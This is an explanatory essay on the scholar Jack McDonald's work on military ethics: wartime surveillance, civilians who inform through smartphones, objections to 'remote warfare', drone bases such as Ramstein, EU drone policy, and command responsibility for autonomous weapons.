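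The reductivist also has a better answer about invaders. If war in itself permits surveillance, an army that has invaded its neighbour without cause may fingerprint the people it has conquered, on the same terms as the defenders may fingerprint suspected saboteurs. A reductivist can say that the invaders had no right to take fingerprints because they had no right to be there.

The nearest published alternative to McDonald's view comes from Cécile Fabre, whose modest form of cosmopolitanism he had used to criticise the drone campaign. In *Reply to Critics*, she is defending her own book on espionage, not responding to him. She thinks spying is justified only as a way to protect individuals' fundamental rights, but she also takes harm to society into account. She accepts that mass recruitment of informants spreads distrust through a community, and that some kinds of espionage do more long-term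 damage than her book allowed for. She opposes facial recognition as a tool of war, including Ukraine's use of it to identify Russian soldiers, partly because she expects its harms in peacetime to outweigh its wartime benefits. She also recognises a trade-off like McDonald's, in that giving up mass recruitment of informants could lead to deaths in the short term, which she says "may well be a price worth paying".

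Fabre's position suggests that McDonald has overstated the case against evaluative individualism. A town where people are afraid to use the phone is worse because of what happens to the people in it, and an individualist can take that harm into account. McDonald's case against descriptive individualism is stronger, because a database can go on doing harm long after the people who built it have moved to other jobs.

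These objections don't refute his basic claim that the harm of gathering information belongs in the moral assessment of war. A reductivist who defends the surveillance has to weigh that harm too. It is less clear that the harm counts against the soldier who uses the information. If analysts record a whole town's calls and a pilot uses the results to avoid hitting a school, the pilot has done the right thing even if the recording was wrong.

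McDonald may say more about limits in his planned book on data ethics, which King's College London did not yet list among his publications in June 2026.

### Breaking in to find out

In a 2017 chapter on electronic attacks, McDonald had already examined a case in which it is hard to look at a target without risking harm to it. A soldier can study a building through binoculars without touching it, but a hacker has to break into a computer network to see what it does, a step specialists call computer network exploitation. Without substantial help from an insider, the hacker cannot know beforehand how the network is laid out or whether it serves, for example, an air-defence battery or a hospital, and he cannot be sure that breaking in will do no damage.

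This makes the rule of distinction hard to apply. If breaking in counts as an attack, the hacker has to attack the network to learn whether he may attack it. He may also be unable to tell where the network ends or what else is connected to it. If he releases a virus that operates by itself, people will hold him responsible for what it does. McDonald thinks these problems can be solved, but not by taking a rule developed for people fighting people and applying it to networks unchanged.

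### Civilians with phones

Civilians have always passed information to armies. McDonald (2025), in *Digital Connectivity and Digital Informants in War*, argues that smartphones have made civilians much more dangerous to the soldiers they observe. A villager who reported a tank in 1944 had to describe it and say where it was, and the listener had to decide whether to believe him. A villager today can send a photograph with location data, which lets the recipient identify the tank and find it on a map, perhaps within seconds of the photograph being taken. He needs no training or earlier contact with either side.

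Under the law of armed conflict, civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection from attack for a time, while those who help only indirectly keep it. The International Committee of the Red Cross accepted in 2023 that digital acts can count as direct participation. McDonald describes two ways of applying these rules to informants and finds both unsatisfactory.

The restrictive reading, which McDonald associates with the Red Cross and other humanitarian organisations, keeps the exception as narrow as possible. At its most extreme, soldiers may attack an informant only if the other side uses the information directly for an attack, and only during the second or so it takes to send. McDonald objects that soldiers cannot know what the enemy will do with a photograph and cannot time a shot to the moment it is sent, so in practice the informant is safe from attack even while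 helping to kill those soldiers.

The expansive reading treats informants as targets more readily, but it is hard to say where it would stop. Many researchers locate military sites from public photographs and satellite images, and some of their results would be more useful to an attacker than the position of one tank. If a researcher who sends a location straight to an army is a target, it is difficult to explain why one who does the same work and publishes it online is not.

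McDonald concludes that it is hard to justify any principle that covers digital informants without also covering a huge number of other people with internet access. He doesn't say at what point a civilian with a phone becomes a participant. States can choose a policy, but he doubts that they will find a perfect one.

Some other writers are more confident in the existing rules. *Will the centre hold?* (2023) echoes his worry that civilians' digital activities are eroding distinction, but finds that they count as direct participation only in narrow circumstances. In *The Digital in War* (2025), their introduction to the Carnegie collection, Feldstein and Ford report that another contributor, Aurel Sari, denies that technology has fully collapsed the divide between combatants and civilians.

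McDonald's objection to the restrictive reading is also weaker than it looks. Soldiers who may not shoot an informant can still move, jam the signal, or take the phone and detain its owner. Supporters of the restrictive reading may want a rule that soldiers can almost never use to justify killing a civilian. But the rule leaves soldiers under fire with few good options when they can't reach the informant, and McDonald is right to worry about what they will do if nobody has trained them for that situation.

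McDonald wants states to act in two areas, military training and the design of government apps. Armies have taught their soldiers to think of civilians as bystanders, and without new procedures each unit will improvise and some may commit war crimes. Ukraine has put a tool for reporting Russian forces into its general platform for digital public services. McDonald argues that people will find it harder to stay neutral if they cannot use other government services without also having the reporting tool. A separate app would let them choose, although an occupying army could then treat having it on a phone as evidence against the owner.

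### Wars without fighting

McDonald also wrote the chapter on participants in Jonsson and Käihkö's *Non-Military Warfare* (2025). The book is about means such as cyberattacks, disinformation, political manipulation and legal strategies, which states use alongside military operations or in place of them (Swedish Defence University, *When war is no longer fought only with weapons*, 2025).

It is harder to tell who is taking part in a disinformation campaign than in the case of the informant, who is reporting on a battle. The legal test is whether a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities, and a disinformation campaign may involve none. Suppose a pensioner forwards a forged video to her friends, believing it to be real. She is helping the campaign, and its organisers may have been counting on people like her. A government that calls the campaign a war has to decide whether she is a participant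 or a victim.

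## How does he think drones, autonomous weapons and AI change war?

McDonald thinks the alliances, bases and communications behind drones matter more than what the aircraft can do, because they let governments use force far away and in small amounts. He has written much more about drones than about autonomous weapons or AI. But in his work on drones he asks who is accountable for a strike when dozens of people in several countries contributed to it, and that question is even harder to answer when a weapon chooses its own targets.

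### Four objections to "remote warfare"

*Remote warfare* is a label for military intervention at a distance without large numbers of one's own ground troops. Researchers and campaigners have applied it to drone strikes, special forces raids, private military contractors, training missions and cyberattacks. In a 2021 article, McDonald gives four reasons why these activities do not make up a type of war.

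He first objects that the label "remote warfare" has no clear opposite. One campaign group defined it as air and drone strikes combined with special forces, intelligence operatives, contractors and training teams on the ground. Most modern armed forces use all of these in any intervention, so it is hard to say what a non-remote intervention would look like, or how many soldiers a government would have to send for it to count as one.

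The activities also have little in common. A contractor guarding a convoy, an officer teaching foreign recruits to shoot and a hacker breaking into a power station use different equipment, and only some of them kill anyone.

Critics also object to them for different reasons. People who oppose drone strikes often dislike killing by someone who runs no risk. Critics of special forces tend to complain about secrecy, and critics of training missions worry that the trainers will get drawn into local politics. McDonald suggests that writers have come to use "remote" for whatever they think ought to be closer, whether that is danger, public debate or political control.

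Finally, it isn't clear what is new about remote warfare. Some writers trace it to the European empires, which used aircraft between the world wars to control rebellious populations cheaply. If states have always looked for cheap ways to control distant places, researchers need to explain why doing so has become a problem now.

The lack of a clear opposite is the weakest of these reasons. "Guerrilla war" has blurred edges too, but historians still find it useful. The variety of complaints is a better reason to drop the category, because a reform that satisfies one group of critics may do nothing for another. Publishing the number of drone strikes would make the strikes less secret but leave the pilots just as safe.

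### Four problems of legitimacy

McDonald proposes treating remote warfare as a group of problems about *legitimacy*, meaning whether other people accept a use of force as rightful. He links the problems by what Wittgenstein called family resemblance, meaning that they have overlapping similarities but no single feature common to them all.

They arise from *military capabilities*, which include both a weapon and the training, bases and communications that make it usable. McDonald is interested in capabilities that depend on partners or are meant to create them. He argues that allied forces can now work together in many more ways, and that politicians can now direct distant fighting in far greater detail. By the mid-1990s, officers in the Pentagon could watch live battlefield footage, and in 2011 Obama followed the raid that killed Osama bin Laden as it happened.

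One problem is *selective control*, a government's ability to choose how deeply to get involved in a war and how much of the danger to leave to its partners. If it sends aircraft and advisers while a local militia does the ground fighting, most of the dead will be local. In Syria, rival outside powers even set up channels to keep their forces from clashing by accident.

Another is *state agency*, a state's ability to shape a conflict without openly breaking the international rules on the use of force. For example, outside powers gained an army on the ground against Islamic State by backing the Syrian Democratic Forces, a local alliance, without sending conventional armies of their own.

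The third, *government agency*, concerns limits at home. In August 2013 the House of Commons voted against bombing Syria. British drones later flew over the country to gather intelligence for coalition partners who could strike there. The example is imperfect because MPs had voted on attacking the Syrian government, while the flights were part of the campaign against Islamic State. But it does show that a vote against bombing does little to restrain a government that can support its allies' strikes instead.

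The last problem is *responsibility*. Crews in different countries can pass control of a drone to one another in mid-flight, and a strike may rely on intelligence from several allies. McDonald argues that states working through partners create an image of not being responsible, even though they still are. The image is often convincing because outsiders can't reconstruct what happened.

### Ramstein and Niger

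American drones depend on bases in other countries. The aircraft need an airfield within reach of their targets, and McDonald cites Niger as a country that hosted one. Pilots in the United States control drones over the Middle East through a satellite uplink at Ramstein Air Base in Germany.

American forces have used Ramstein since 1953, and NATO's shared bases in Germany existed mainly to defend Europe against the Soviet Union. Advances in communications in the 1990s made it possible for American forces to use the data links there to control the release of weapons thousands of kilometres away. Germany thus became part of the American drone campaign through a base it had accepted for a different purpose.

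McDonald doesn't think Germany could have stopped the strikes. Ramstein was neither necessary nor sufficient for them, and he expects the Americans would have found another route for the data. But the base made it easier for a president to act without asking Congress for much.

People whose relatives had died in the strikes took Germany to court. In 2019, a court ruled in a case brought by Yemenis that the government had to assess whether American strikes were lawful and work towards making sure they were. McDonald calls this a partial success, and notes that nobody punished Germany. A higher court overturned the ruling in 2020, and the Constitutional Court rejected the Yemenis' complaint in 2025.

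The case leads him to warn that an attack in Yemen could weaken an alliance in Europe. European states need American bases for their own defence, but each controversial strike gives campaigners a reason to oppose those bases. His own evidence supports the warning only modestly. He finds that the states that hosted drone bases suffered no significant domestic consequences, and the German lawsuits did not close Ramstein. The warning would be more convincing if he could point to a government that had closed or refused a base because of drone strikes.

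### Advice to the European Union

Three years earlier, in *Drones and the European Union*, McDonald (2018) had looked at the same partnerships from the allies' point of view. The European Parliament and civil society groups wanted EU states to adopt a common position on armed drones. A new European Defence Fund was about to pay for joint development of military technology, and campaigners feared that states would build armed drones together before agreeing on when it was lawful to use them.

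He doubted that the EU would agree on a common standard soon. Britain, still a member at the time, used armed drones routinely, France had decided to arm its own, and Luxembourg and Malta had no plans to buy any. States that had suffered terrorist attacks might read the law more permissively than others. Each country also had its own intelligence-sharing arrangements and was unlikely to rewrite them for a drone policy. McDonald suggested that the states that used or planned to use armed drones should first reach an understanding among themselves, which could then be the basis for a wider EU position. He thought the discussion would be worthwhile even if it never produced a single standard.

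His main recommendations were about working with allies:

- States should look together for gaps in accountability, especially where one country supplies intelligence and another carries out the strike.
- They should investigate mistakes openly and pay for enough investigators to find them.
- They should agree on how to avoid *complicity*, which means helping another state to do something unlawful.
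- Where they can't reveal the details of an operation, they should at least publish their policies on giving non-lethal help to partners who kill.

Complicity is the hardest of these. Suppose a Dutch intelligence agency gives the Americans a phone number, and they use it to find and kill a man in Somalia. If the Netherlands does not accept the American view that the war with al-Qaeda extends to Somalia, it may have helped with a killing it considers illegal. McDonald advises states to identify such risks in advance, restrict the help they give and monitor what their partners do with it.

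Coalitions already have one safeguard, the "red card", which lets a country withdraw its forces from an operation that would break its own rules. This works well for aircraft, which a commander can order home, but badly for intelligence, because a country can't take back a phone number once an ally has it. European states also have limited leverage because they rely on American communications networks to fly their own drones far from home, and McDonald thought replacing those networks would be very expensive.

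Some of his advice is mainly about public perception. He says that open investigations will improve the public's view of drones, and that people are often alarmed by practices that are routine in any air campaign. The second point is fair in cases such as British pilots serving in American units, which defence correspondents had known about for years. But it is no answer to people who want to know whether a particular killing was justified.

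His own example, the case of Reyaad Khan, shows the difficulty. An RAF drone killed Khan, a suspected terrorist, in Syria in 2015, when Britain did not claim to be a party to the armed conflict there. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee investigated but did not receive the documents on which ministers had based their decision, and it reported that it could not be sure it had the full facts. The committee needed the right to see those documents, which a published policy on drone strikes would not have given it.

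The idea of shared European guidance persisted after Britain left the EU. In *Military drones in Europe*, a later Chatham House paper, Dorsey and Amaral (2021) proposed that the EU and Britain work together on best practice for transparency and accountability in the use of armed drones.

The weapons have changed more than McDonald's advice. In 2018 he wrote that states flew armed drones only where nobody could easily shoot them down, because the aircraft were slow and poorly defended. He noted that small drones could devastate targets such as Ukrainian ammunition stores, but he treated them mainly as a tool of armed groups. By May 2025, drones had caused more casualties in Ukraine than any other weapon, according to *Military drone systems in the EU and global context* (Clapp, 2025).

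Much of McDonald's account of partnerships does not apply to a soldier flying a cheap drone from a trench a few kilometres from his target. The soldier needs no satellite uplink in Germany and no government's permission to use an airfield. McDonald's 2021 article allows for this by separating local drone use from the worldwide reach that only a few states have. The legitimacy problems he describes apply mostly to worldwide drone operations, and the war in Ukraine has made these a much smaller part of drone warfare.

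### Who answers for an autonomous weapon?

A person still decides when an American Reaper drone fires. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so if it destroys a school bus, perhaps nobody chose to attack it. One option is to blame a commander under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, the subject of McDonald's 2019 chapter "Autonomous Agents and Command Responsibility".

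The doctrine holds commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Zamani (2025), in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, traces its modern form to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a tribunal convicted for failing to stop atrocities by his troops. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, now requires prosecutors to prove three things:

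- The accused was the superior of the people who committed the crimes.
- He knew about the crimes or should have known.
- He did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them.

The doctrine of command responsibility easily covers a colonel who hears that one of his platoons is shooting prisoners and does nothing. Zamani, a lecturer in international law, argues that it is harder to apply to a colonel who deploys an autonomous weapon. It is difficult to call a machine a subordinate, and if it takes no human input after launch, a prosecutor will struggle to show that the colonel had "effective control" over it. He may not understand the system well enough to foresee what it will do, and its developers may not be able to explain its decisions, so it is hard to say what he should have known. The duty to punish also makes little sense, because no one can punish a machine.

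Zamani adds that the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so merely accepting a risk is not enough for a conviction. This is a serious obstacle to charging a commander with committing the crime himself. It is less of an obstacle to command responsibility, under which a military commander can be guilty because he should have known of the crime.

The doctrine has a more basic problem with machines. It holds a commander responsible for somebody else's crime, but war crimes normally require a guilty mind, which a machine doesn't have. If a weapon attacks the bus by itself, the commander may have had no subordinate's crime to prevent.

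Zamani surveys several proposed ways round this. Paola Gaeta would treat the weapon as an unwitting intermediary, so a person who controlled the circumstances and foresaw the result would be directly guilty of the crime. The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposes collective liability for those who design, deploy or supervise a system, provided they were aware of foreseeable harm. Gabriel Hallevy would let courts hold the system itself criminally liable, as they do companies. Commanders could also record their instructions before a launch so that investigators have something to check, although a machine might misread the instructions.

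Gaeta's approach seems the most promising because it judges the commander on a decision he really made. An officer who sends a weapon he doesn't understand into a crowded town has done something wrong before the weapon picks a target. Punishing the machine would achieve very little, because it has no money to pay a fine and, unlike a company, no shareholders who would care.

Others doubt that machines fundamentally change the moral structure of war. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), for example, presents AI as continuing and speeding up a long trend, from artillery to strategic bombing, of weapons that put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it. This view is compatible with most of what Zamani says, because we can be sure that an officer did wrong and still find that no existing crime fits what he did.

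Zamani worries that engineers, planners, operators and trainers will all share in a decision until nobody is clearly responsible for it. McDonald found the same difficulty in drone strikes where a person fired the missile, so autonomy makes the problem worse but didn't create it. *Autonomous cyber weapons and command responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) applies the three elements of command responsibility to autonomous cyber weapons, which would include the self-operating virus in McDonald's chapter on electronic attacks.

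In his first book, he argued that the armed forces could defend some killings that the CIA could not, because they had better ways of assigning responsibility. By that standard, an army that used autonomous weapons without first deciding who would be responsible for them would lose that advantage.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014, but they have not agreed on a binding treaty.

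### War and its surroundings

McDonald's third book, *What Is War For?* (2023), puts technology in a wider setting. Writers on war often distinguish its nature, which they consider permanent, from its character, which changes over time. According to King's College London's summary, McDonald argues that we can fully explain war's changing character only by considering its changing material and social context.

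The material context includes much more than weapons. In a podcast about the book, McDonald (2023) discusses civilian technologies such as railways and the telegraph, which also shaped how states fought. A government with railways could move an army in days instead of weeks. Smartphones are a recent equivalent, as his work on digital informants shows.

The social context includes what people expect of their armed forces. In his 2018 paper, McDonald describes modern operations as taking place in a "goldfish bowl". Civilians film the results of an air strike, and monitoring groups may publish their findings before the military finishes its own investigation. The same kind of bomb that drew no comment in an earlier war can now lead to a court case.

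The thesis is useful against the expectation that a new weapon will transform war by itself, but it is very broad. Almost any change in war has some material or social cause, so it is hard to imagine a case that would count against it. The thesis is more informative when McDonald applies it to a specific case such as Ramstein, where a change in communications gave an old base a new use and caused a new controversy in German politics.

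### Military AI

None of the publications that King's lists for McDonald is about AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or the risk of an AI catastrophe. The list is only a selection, and his choice of other subjects isn't evidence of what he thinks about these.

His approach to drones suggests what to examine when armed forces adopt AI. If a capability includes people, training and communications, buying the software is not enough. Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly argues, in an essay on automated targeting, that precision weapons and unmanned vehicles put heavy demands on training and logistics and need whole organisations devoted to finding targets. The American experience fits this too. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks to the rapid AI transformation the Pentagon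 has called for.

AI has been used in combat despite the bottlenecks. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a March podcast, Bateman and Manson (2026) discussed the war in Iran, which the introduction called America's "first full-scale AI war", and fully autonomous weapons that were already in testing. The public did not know which military decisions the Americans were automating or how well the systems worked.

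McDonald had described a smaller version of this problem in 2021. He observed that drone strikes are the form of remote warfare outsiders can see most easily, because they leave craters, wreckage and witnesses, but that outsiders can't see the data processing that led to them. An investigator at a bombed house may be able to identify the missile from its fragments, but will find no evidence there of whether an analyst or a program chose the house.
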